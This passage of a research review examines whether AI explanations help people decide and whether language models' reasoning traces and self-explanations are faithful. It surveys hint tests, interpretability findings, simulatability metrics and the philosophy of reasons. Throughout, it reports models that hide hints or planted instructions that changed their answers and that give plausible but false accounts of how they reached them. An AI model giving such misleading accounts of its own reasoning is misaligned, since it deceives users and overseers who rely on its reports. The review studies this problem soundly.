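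Seven people in the group with explanations changed an answer to match the AI's at least once, compared with ten in the other group. The difference wasn't significant, so it doesn't show that bogus explanations reduce reliance. When the AI contradicted them, both groups switched 8% of the time on average. The group with explanations had also done better before seeing any advice (70% correct, compared with 63%), so its members had more reason to keep their answers.

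Schemmer and colleagues' two measures are more informative here. Participants who were initially wrong switched to the right answer only 11% of the time, with or without explanations. Those who were initially right gave up their answer 7% of the time with explanations and 9% without. Participants therefore ignored nearly all of the AI's advice, good and bad. By the strategy-graded standard this was reasonable, since most people were better at the task than the AI, which was right half the time.

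The group with explanations still reported more trust in the AI, with a median of −0.22 compared with −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2, although only 31 people completed that questionnaire. Some explanations mentioned things such as the singer's delivery, even though the researchers had said that the AI knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics, and nobody remarked on this. The experiment therefore shows that people can fail to notice that an explanation is false and still not act on it, but it doesn't rule out that bogus explanations do harm when people have no opinion of their own.

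### Doctors and patients

In Kayser and colleagues' experiment with chest X-rays, explanations made no significant difference to accuracy overall. But when the AI's advice was wrong, people who saw only explanations in words were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than people who saw both words and a saliency map, and 6.2 points less accurate than people who saw only the map. Yet participants ranked explanations in words best on average and saliency maps worst.

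Three radiologists had rated how much clinically correct information each explanation contained. These ratings did not measure faithfulness, since an explanation can describe an X-ray correctly without describing how the classifier worked. Good explanations of wrong advice misled people, and those in words made participants 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. But when good explanations accompanied right advice and poor ones accompanied wrong advice, words and a map together improved accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation.

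As with the highlights in Jacovi and Goldberg's invented system, the quality of an explanation is a useful clue if it tends to be lower when the advice is wrong. It generally was lower in Kayser and colleagues' material, but they selected cases to cover all levels of quality evenly, so the experiment doesn't show how reliable the clue would be in a hospital.

Training seems to affect whether explanations help. A study of skin disease diagnosis led by Orson Xu of Columbia University, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, included 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a language model's explanations improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than its diagnosis alone did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with the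 explanations and by 14.6% with the diagnosis alone. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

The physicians resisted wrong advice much better, although Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* notes that training did not completely remove the effect. Adding explanations to the diagnosis did not make them more accurate. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explained advice and by 25.8% with the diagnosis alone, but the difference was not significant. The explanations did bring their confidence closer to their accuracy, which could help a doctor decide when to ask for a second opinion.

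Some specialists have gained more from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added (p = 0.013). Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to finding melanomas and recognising harmless moles. The gain was small and uneven, as 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The same people took part with and without explanations, so practice may have contributed to the gain if the explanations came second.

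### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* offers a theory of why explanations so rarely help. It argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets someone verify the output. A line drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld think most tasks don't allow such easy checks, whatever the explanation.

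Verifying an explanation is different from verifying an output. A loan officer who has confirmed explanation B by rerunning the model still won't know whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. According to this theory, even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help her decide.

The theory fits Marusich and colleagues' results well. No argument about a student's study time and absences can prove that the student will pass, and the explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy. The theory also fits the contrast between lay people and physicians, since physicians can check a claim about a skin lesion against the picture and lay people often can't. But the physicians did no better with explanations than with the diagnosis alone, so being able to check an explanation doesn't guarantee that it will help.

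Palod and colleagues' results appear to be a counterexample. They chose problems that participants couldn't solve, yet on the problems that participants said they didn't know how to solve, accuracy was 58.9% with traces and 46.7% with the answer alone. Fok and Weld could reply that checking a step is often easier than finding it. For example, one problem requires noticing that x² cos x has the same value at x and −x. A student might never think of using this fact but could confirm it after reading it in the trace. That would explain the result, but nobody recorded whether participants checked any steps.

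### The cost of checking

Even when people can check an answer, they may decide it isn't worth the effort. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies in which 731 people worked through mazes with a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money people could earn by being right. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking much easier than solving the maze unaided. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and that over-reliance isn't just an unavoidable bias.

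This could help explain why Marusich and colleagues' participants followed wrong predictions, since they received a flat $5 however well they did. It fits other results less well. Kayser and colleagues doubled the pay of the top fifth of participants, which gave people a reason to check, but explanations in words still led to over-reliance. People also spent longer on each X-ray with these explanations (42.8 seconds, compared to 36.0 without any), so they weren't simply skipping the work. They may have spent the extra time reading the explanation rather than looking for evidence against it.

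In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people did slightly worse with summaries than with full traces, though nobody tested whether the difference was significant. One might also expect the opposite from the theory, since a shorter explanation should take less effort to check. But a summary may leave out the step that contains the mistake, and it makes checking easier only if it keeps what the reader needs to check.

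### Evidence for and against

Miller, whose survey describes how people explain things to each other, later argued that AI systems should stop giving recommendations. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he objects that a recommendation takes control away from the person making the decision, and that explaining it afterwards doesn't match how people make decisions. He proposes that the person consider several hypotheses while the system gives evidence for and against each. For example, a loan officer would see that a low income and a listed postcode are evidence that the applicant will default, that a single missed payment is weak evidence, and perhaps that six years in the same job is evidence that the applicant will repay.

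Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested this approach in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). People made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than when it gave them recommendations, but they also rejected good advice slightly more often. Palod and colleagues' arguments for and against the AI's answer only partially test Miller's idea, because participants still saw that answer first and considered no alternatives. People rejected more wrong answers with these arguments than with reasoning traces, but they also rejected more right ones.

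Another way to leave people in control is to have them decide before they see any advice. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the skin disease findings suggest this might reduce over-reliance. When Spillner and colleagues used that order with the Eurovision songs, participants ignored almost all the advice, good and bad. The researchers suspect that committing to an answer makes people reluctant to change it. A hospital that adopted this rule would need to measure how often doctors rejected the AI's correct diagnoses as well as how often they accepted its wrong ones.

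Presenting both sides also doesn't ensure that the arguments are good. The argument against one correct answer was that "the symmetry property might be misapplied" and that there could be errors in the integration. These warnings could apply to almost any solution and don't identify a mistake in this one. Miller's approach requires evidence about the particular case, but a language model told to argue against an answer will usually produce an argument whether or not such evidence exists.

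## Whether language models' accounts of themselves are faithful

A language model asked to explain its answer will nearly always produce an explanation, whether or not it describes how the model reached that answer. Language models learn to predict the next word in text that people wrote, and developers then train them further on which replies people prefer. Neither kind of training compares an explanation with the calculation behind the answer. The training of the game-playing system that Lipton discusses didn't make this comparison either, so its explainer could learn to output "to avoid the pit" even if the agent had jumped because of a cloud.

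Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) remarks that reasoning traces sound like something a tutor might tell a student, and asks whether they reflect the work the model is doing. They would sound that way whether or not they did, because the training text contains so many worked solutions. This makes language models' accounts of themselves harder to judge than most other explanations. A false paragraph can read as smoothly as a true one, whereas a saliency map that marks empty sky at least looks odd.

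### Before the answer and after it

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application and outputs "approve" or "refuse". The model refuses the applicant and, when she asks why, cites her missed payment. This self-explanation can't have affected the refusal, because the model wrote it afterwards. It could still be true, but only if the model's training happened to make its explanations match its decisions.

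Now suppose the model writes a trace first: "The applicant has missed a payment, which suggests a risk of default." Each word that a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next word, so this sentence may well have contributed to the refusal. But the listed postcode could have led the model to write about the missed payment instead of, say, the applicant's steady job. The trace would then have influenced the decision but left out the postcode, which decided it. To discover this, the bank would have to change the postcode and run the model again from the beginning, because deleting the sentence wouldn't reveal it.

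*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests whether models disclose reasons that researchers planted in their reasoning traces. Each planted text is an instruction to leave an expected item out of the answer, with a justification. In one version, the reason for leaving out Einstein is that pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name, and in another it is hatred for humans. As the title indicates, the planted text changed the models' answers, but they didn't mention it when they later explained those answers.

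### Tests with planted hints

Most evidence that these accounts are unfaithful comes from experiments that add a bias to the prompt. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with biased prompts. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) and write reasoning to support it, almost never mentioning the pattern. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

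Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the design because comparing answers with and without the hint shows whether the hint changed the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to newer models that write long reasoning traces before answering. They added hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

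*Thought Branches* (2025) considers two ways a hint can change an answer without appearing in the trace. The hint might make the model write an illogical step that it would otherwise recognise as a mistake, or it might slightly bias many sentences. To find out which, the researchers restart the model at different points in the trace and see how the answers change. If the postcode had slightly biased many sentences in the loan model's trace, each could still be true and reasonable, and a reader would find nothing wrong.

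Later studies disagree about how often models mention hints. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025) reports that models systematically underreported hints across over 9,000 test cases. But *Lie to Me* (2026), which covers 12 reasoning models, found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of traces and only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Many users see only the answer, or a summary of the trace, and would miss most of these acknowledgements. The researchers counted acknowledgements by searching for keywords, which can't reliably distinguish a trace that relies on a hint from one that mentions and dismisses it.

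Mentioning a hint is also unfaithful if the hint made no difference. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* They gave models posts from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, added the user's opinion, and asked the models to explain their verdicts. All the verdicts agreed with the user, but for each model the opinion had changed the verdict in 150 cases and made no difference in another 150. They also trained the models on explanations backed by experiments, then tested the models again.

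| Who explained the verdict | Cited the opinion when it made the difference | Cited the opinion when it didn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 61% | 31% |

After training, the smaller model attributed its verdicts to the user's opinion almost every time, so its explanations were hardly more informative than before. A study limited to cases where the opinion mattered would have reported an improvement from 1% to 84%. The larger model learned to some extent to distinguish those cases from ones where the opinion made no difference. Claude Opus 4.8, which explained the same verdicts as an outside observer, attributed them to the opinion every time.

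Hint tests may also become less useful as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that these tests need models that are misled by the hint, and newer models are misled less often. Karvonen and colleagues ran into this problem with Qwen3.5-397B, which rarely gave consistently wrong answers to exam questions, so they had to let some hints point to the right answer.

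Developers have been cautious about what their models' traces show. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Anthropic has also used tools that read a model's internals to look for reasoning the model doesn't put into words. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the system cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 (the latter from June 2026) present most of those results with caveats about their reliability.

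### How a model adds two numbers

Researchers can compare a model's computation with its account of itself more directly by looking inside the model. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the programmer Willison (2025) describes two papers that Anthropic published in March 2025. One presents a method for tracing the intermediate steps between a model's input and its output, and the other applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

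In one case, Anthropic studied how a language model added 36 and 59. Some of the model's internal features estimated the total at about 92, while others computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

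The explanation describes a correct way to add, and the model probably learned it from the many descriptions of addition in its training text. But the researchers found no carrying in the steps that produced the answer. The model had learned to calculate sums separately, from having to predict their results.

The evidence about the internal steps is indirect. To trace them, the researchers replaced parts of the model with more readable parts, and the resulting model gave the same output as the original only about half the time. The school explanation is also partly right, since the model did use the last digits. And the model did this sum without writing anything down. If it had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", it could have used those words to get the answer.

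### Whether an omission makes a trace unfaithful

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) accept that reasoning traces often improve a model's answers, but they object to treating a trace as an explanation of how the model works. They argue that traces can be misleading and are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for trustworthy interpretability. The hint experiments support the claim that a trace isn't sufficient, since a reader can have the whole trace and still miss what changed the answer. A trace isn't always necessary either, because someone can learn what an answer depends on by changing the question and running the model again.

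Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests confuse being unfaithful with being incomplete. A language model runs a huge number of calculations in parallel, so an account of them in a sequence of sentences must leave something out. When they tested models on questions that take several steps of reasoning, many of the traces that the hint test marked as unfaithful were faithful by other metrics, more than half of them for some models.

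This is a fair defence of a trace that describes most of the reasoning accurately and omits a minor influence. It works less well when the omitted hint changed the answer, because the trace then leaves out what made the difference, just as explanation A leaves out the postcode.

Another argument for traces is that they should be more informative when a model can't do the task without them. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each word it writes. It may be able to add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, but not to do a long series of calculations in which each depends on the last. It has to write down the intermediate results and read them back, so the trace must contain information that the answer depends on. The school arithmetic problems in Levy and colleagues' study were probably too easy to require this.

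The argument is convincing for calculations and long plans, but less so for biases. The loan model may need to write down a repayment schedule to work out what the applicant can afford, but her postcode can count against her without the model writing anything down. A model can also follow a hint in a multiple-choice question without any working, so the hint results don't show that traces are equally uninformative about long calculations.

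*Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses a method that could tell these cases apart. It stops DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b partway through a trace and forces it to answer immediately. It also gives the unfinished trace to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has to infer the coming answer from the text without solving the problem itself. If the interrupted model already gives its final answer while the text so far reads as if the options were still open, the rest of the trace is a poor guide to how the model reached that answer.

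### Predicting models from their explanations

Mayne and colleagues study faithfulness with a simulation test in which language models make the predictions. They tested 18 models, including leading ones from late 2025, on seven datasets covering topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas.

In a typical case, a model reads a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another language model, the predictor, then reads about a real patient from the same data who differs in one or two respects, and predicts what the first model will say about that patient. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers used five predictors and 7,000 pairs of cases, and calculated the Normalized Simulatability Gain:

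NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

The denominator is the share of predictions that were wrong without the explanation, so NSG measures how much of the possible improvement the explanation achieves. For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to about 82%, a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, which gives an NSG of about 35%. An NSG of 100% would mean the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative value would mean they made predictions worse overall.

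| Model that explained itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.2% | 80.3% | 29.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
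| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions. Very small models gave the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size, bigger models had no clear advantage. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, had the highest score.

Some explanations were much more misleading than the averages suggest. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would choose to continue again.

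Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6–9% for the larger ones they list. The label is somewhat too strong, because it also covers cases where the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation.

The gains also varied widely with the subject, from an average NSG of 42.8% for diabetes to 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. A smaller test on questions about social stereotypes also gave low scores, 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. In predictions of income, changing a person's education made misleading explanations more common, but changing their race, sex or age did not, which suggests that the models had not learned to conceal their biases.

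### Whether models have special knowledge of themselves

The improvement might have little to do with how the model decided. Without an explanation, the predictors expected a model's answer to change too often. When the answer had stayed the same, for example, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without an explanation and 18% of the time with one. Any sensible argument for the original answer might have had a similar effect.

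Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each self-explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. If a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that outsiders lack, its own explanations should help more. They did for all five model families, but only slightly. With GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% for self-explanations and 31.7% for the substitutes. With Gemma 3 models, which write no separate trace, the figures were 35.0% and 33.2%.

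The researchers take this as evidence of self-knowledge. By the same figures, however, explanations from other models achieved between 88% and 95% of the gain, so another model could supply most of what helped the predictors without knowing how the first one had decided.

Karvonen and colleagues tested for privileged access in a different way and found none. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each was trained on 23,944 examples about itself and the same number about the other model. Neither model predicted itself better than the other predicted it. Belinda Li and colleagues had found such an advantage with the same two models in a hint test, so the effect may be fragile.

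The two results are compatible. Mayne and colleagues' outsiders were given only one answer from the model whose decision they were explaining, while Karvonen and colleagues' outsiders had learned from thousands of examples of the other model's behaviour. A model may explain its own decisions slightly better than an outsider because its explanations and decisions reflect the same general habits, such as giving a lot of weight to education. An outsider could learn those habits from examples. Neither experiment shows that a model can observe the steps behind a particular answer.

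### Traces compared with explanations written afterwards

If traces help to produce answers and self-explanations don't, traces might predict a model's behaviour better. Three studies from 2026 tested this with language models as predictors, and each got a different result.

| Study | What the predictor had to predict | Gain from traces | Gain from explanations afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
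| *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* | answer to another question about the same passage | 18–24 points | 3–4 points |
| *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, weaker predictor | answer to an altered yes-or-no question | 30 points | 32 points |
| The same study, stronger predictor | answer to an altered yes-or-no question | 15 points | 16 points |
| Mayne and colleagues, Qwen 3 models only | decision on a case that differs in one or two facts | smaller | larger |

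Much of the large gain from traces in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* is due to the task, whose follow-up questions concern the same passage of text. A trace that goes through the passage can therefore help a predictor answer them. For example, one trace includes the statement that the passage doesn't mention the office in the follow-up question. The researchers also gave the predictor one model's trace and had it predict a different model's answers. Traces from Llama-3-8B improved predictions of that model's own answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so about three quarters of the gain didn't depend on which model had written the trace.

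In Mayne and colleagues' cases, an explanation that names the two or three most important facts is more useful than a long discussion. The traces were 722 words long, compared with 135 for the explanations, and the researchers suggest that predictors had more trouble finding the relevant parts in the traces.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* also tested feature attributions. Naming the most influential sentence in the passage improved predictions by 10–17 points. This gain was smaller than the gain from the model's trace, but several times the gain from the explanation the model wrote after answering. When another language model rewrote the attribution in more fluent prose, the gain fell to about 2 points.

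Explanations that help language models predict a model's behavior don't necessarily help people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, the human volunteers' predictions improved by only two points when they had explanations. The language models agreed with the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time, when random guessing would produce 50% agreement. The language models could also decline to guess, so part of their gain may have come from guessing more often once they had an explanation.

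### Explaining unexpected behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations of behaviour that had already surprised an observer. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out responses that seemed unexpected. Claude then edited the prompts to find out what had caused the behaviour, and measured how often it occurred after each edit.

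Qwen3-8B had to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts, and the stated reason in its reasoning trace was that the programme had been a big hit. But *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts. Popularity sounds more plausible than list position as a reason, and a reader of the trace would have had no cause to doubt it.

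The models wrote no trace in the main test of self-explanations. A predictor read the conversation, with or without the model's explanation, and judged whether a certain edit would change the model's behaviour. The researchers counted an edit as making a change if it shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no change if the shift was at most 15. They left out behaviour that seemed to vary for no reason, such as a story character's name changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit.

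Ordinary self-explanations from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B didn't make any of five predictors, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, more accurate. Both models were then trained to explain their behaviour in reports that gave causes and supporting experiments. These explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate, because they were specific and confident but often wrong. Strong predictors could already work out a good deal from the conversation, so they had more accuracy to lose by relying on the explanations.

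Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that read the models' internal activity, and none improved the predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt that the researchers had edited and the behaviour, but hardly ever stated that one caused the other. One tool's output stated this in 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

### Why the studies disagree

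Differences between the models can't explain much of the conflict between Mayne and colleagues' result and Karvonen and colleagues', because both studies tested Qwen3-8B. Its explanations had an NSG of 29% in the first study but gave no improvement in the second. Karvonen and colleagues ran it without a trace, but the Gemma 3 models' explanations helped in Mayne and colleagues' study even though those models also produced no trace.

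Karvonen and colleagues are probably right to suggest that the results differed because the tasks did. A patient's record contains a short list of facts, and an explanation of which ones mattered will often apply to the next patient. A conversation can contain hundreds of details, any of which might have caused the response. The researchers also selected behaviour because it was unexpected. A sensible person's reasons will often predict what a model does when it acts as that person would, but not when it chooses a programme for being first on a list. Even within Mayne and colleagues' study, which used the same metric throughout, the gain was seven times as large for diabetes as for moral dilemmas.

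The metrics also contribute to the difference between the two studies' results. Mayne and colleagues' predictors started with only the question and a one-word decision, while Karvonen and colleagues' had a whole conversation to learn from, which left less for an explanation to add. Explanations also helped stronger predictors less within Mayne and colleagues' study, raising Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 11.9 points but that of the more accurate Gemini 3 Flash by only 4.8. But predictor strength can't be the whole reason, since ordinary self-explanations didn't help even the weak predictors in Karvonen and colleagues' study.

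Hint tests give different results from both studies partly because they measure something else. A model could describe its usual criteria well enough to help a predictor and still not mention the hint that changed one answer. An explanation that was accurate about income and missed payments would help someone predict many loan decisions correctly, but it would be no use to the loan applicant if it left out the postcode.

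Prediction tests have the opposite weakness, because a false account of the steps can predict the right outputs. Someone who believes that Claude 3.5 Haiku carries the 1 will correctly predict its answer of 95, along with its answer to every other sum it gets right. More sums would expose the mistake only if the model made errors that carrying wouldn't produce.

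## Whether a coherent account establishes a system's reasons

Many people who receive an explanation never test it. They read that the bank refused a loan because of a missed payment, see from the file that the applicant did miss one, and accept the explanation because it makes sense. We can write their reasoning as an argument:

1. The account is intelligible and fits the input and the output.
2. An account that is intelligible and fits the input and the output probably describes how the output arose.
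3. So the account probably describes how the output arose, and therefore gives the system's reasons.

An account is "coherent" here if it meets the condition in the first premise, which is that readers can follow it and see how it could lead to the output, and that it contradicts neither itself nor the facts of the case.

The first premise is usually the easiest to check, but an account can fit one case but not another. Explanation A, which cites the missed payment, fits the applicant's refusal. It doesn't fit the decision about her colleague, who had the same income and also missed a payment but got the loan. Someone who sees only the applicant's file can't notice this.

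The second premise is the most doubtful. The conclusion also requires an extra step from how the output arose to the system's reasons, but not everything that produces a decision is a reason for it.

### Reasons and causes

Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant who earns too little to make the repayments. Her low income would justify the refusal, but the officer never looked at it. He refused because she had missed a payment and he believes that people who miss payments default. He was also tired, and would have excused the missed payment if he hadn't been. His tiredness helped to cause the refusal, but he wouldn't cite it as a point in favour of refusing.

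Philosophers call the low income a normative reason, which is one that justifies the action, and the missed payment a motivating reason. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) defines a motivating reason as one that moves someone to act, from that person's perspective, whether or not it is a good reason.

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001), the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how a motivating reason explains an action. He thought such a reason consists of an attitude in favour of some kind of action and a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Together, the want and the belief make her action look sensible from her point of view.

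Davidson's main point is that this isn't enough, because people can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. In an example he takes from the philosopher A. I. Melden, a driver approaching a turn knows that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is a signal, and he raises his arm. He had a reason to signal, but he might have been waving to a friend. Davidson concluded that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action.

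Explanation A has the same defect. The missed payment was in the applicant's file and counted against her, but the model would have rejected her application even without it.

Davidson's causal view remains dominant, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but some philosophers hold instead that we explain an action by showing how the agent's reasons made it intelligible to him. *Reasons for Action* (2011) offers another alternative, which it calls minimal and formal. Davidson accepted that giving a reason places an action in a familiar pattern. But the pattern contains both the reason and the action, so pointing to it doesn't explain how they are connected.

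The argument from coherence would fail even if the rival view were right. Whether an action made sense to the agent is a fact about the agent, and an account can make the action make sense to us without getting that fact right.

Davidson's view also doesn't require us to know the whole mechanism. He points out that we can be certain a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. Similarly, someone can rerun a neural network and discover that a postcode decided a case, even if nobody can interpret the network.

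### Whether a model has reasons

The loan formula doesn't want or believe anything, so it has no reasons in Davidson's sense. The bank has reasons, because it wants to avoid losses and believes that the formula will help. If we take "reasons" strictly, the argument's conclusion is false of the formula even when an account correctly describes how the output arose.

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, extends this objection to black-box models in general. On causal views of reasons, he finds it unclear how such a model's states could amount to regarding something as counting in favour of a decision. On interpretative views, an explanation must show the decision in a good light from the decision-maker's perspective, which assumes that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. He argues that black-box models don't meet this condition, and that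 we should describe explanations of them as causal. Talk of reasons may create false expectations and lead people to rely too much on the systems.

Schmidt, Baum and colleagues take the opposite view in *The Reasons of AI Systems*. They argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons (reasons for acting), and they start from the premise that we use AI systems because they work so well for us. *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* argues that someone who acts on a system's recommendation needs an explanation of it to be responsible for the decision, and that reason-giving explanations are often the most suitable. This is a good argument for wanting a system to give reasons, but it doesn't show that the system has reasons.

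*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) assigns "reasons" to parts of a network and reports that intervening on them changes the output as expected. This is evidence about what causes the output, but the same result could occur in a network that doesn't want anything. Graff could therefore accept the result and still call the explanation causal.

Whether a system has motivating reasons or only causes is harder to settle for language models, which can work towards a goal over many steps and explain why one option is better than another. But we don't have to settle this to assess the argument from coherence. Even when an account is coherent, someone still has to find out what made the difference, because the account may cite a motivating reason that the model had but didn't act on or, if the model has only causes, an input that was present but had no effect.

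### Why a coherent account may be false

One objection to the second premise is that many coherent accounts fit the same output. The bank could tell the applicant that she had missed a payment, had not been in her job long enough, or had asked for too much money. If her file confirmed these statements, any of them would make sense of the refusal, but the formula doesn't use the last two.

Babic and colleagues make a similar complaint about LIME. They imagine that a model has refused an applicant called Steve. LIME constructs a simple model that would also have refused him, and reports the simple model's weights as the explanation. Another applicant, Stacey, would get different weights, because a straight line can match a curve at one point but not everywhere. Babic and colleagues call such an explanation a rationalisation.

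This is a little harsh. LIME runs the real model on altered copies of the application, so its weights contain some information about what would change the output. But LIME's agreement with Steve's refusal is no evidence that the weights are right, since the method is designed to produce that agreement.

The same applies to explanations whose parts add up to the output. SHAP uses Shapley values, which were invented to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. In Babic and colleagues' example, Alice and Bob share a taxi that costs $20. If Alice calls it, her ride costs $10 and Bob's joining adds $10. If Bob calls it, his ride costs $15 and Alice's joining adds $5. Averaging each person's two amounts gives Alice a share of $7.50 and Bob $12.50. These shares add up to $20, but so would $10 each, so the correct total doesn't show that this is the right way to divide the fare.

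The account may also come from a process separate from the one that produced the output, as when a language model explains an answer it has already given. A press officer who wasn't present when a minister made a decision can write a sensible account of it from the file. Her account may be right, since she and the minister had the same facts, but the fact that it makes sense doesn't show that the minister reasoned that way.

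Finally, someone may have selected the account because people approve of it. A developer can train a model on readers' ratings of its explanations, and a bank can try several letters on customers and keep the one that causes the fewest complaints. We would then expect the explanation to sound right whether or not it was true.

### How people explain their own choices

We often accept coherent accounts from people, so it matters how reliable such accounts are. Davidson thought that people usually know their own reasons without evidence, but that they can be wrong. A man who poisons Charles may believe he did it to spare Charles pain, when he really wanted Charles out of the way.

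Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that such mistakes are common. In one study, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly.

In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs and then named things such as a detergent. Some pairs were related to a possible answer, as "ocean" and "moon" are to "Tide". Learning these pairs doubled the frequency of the related answers from 10% to 20% on average. When asked why they had given an answer, students almost never mentioned the word pairs, but said things like "Tide is the best-known detergent".

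Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a judgement by considering what could plausibly have caused it, rather than by observing how they reached it. Nisbett and Bellows tested this idea experimentally. Participants read a long application for a job as a counsellor and rated the applicant in four ways. The researchers varied five facts about her, such as whether she had excellent academic results and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. Participants then said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Other people, the observers, read only a brief description of each fact and guessed its influence.

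In the following table, a correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be no relationship.

| Rating | Participants' reports and the real effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

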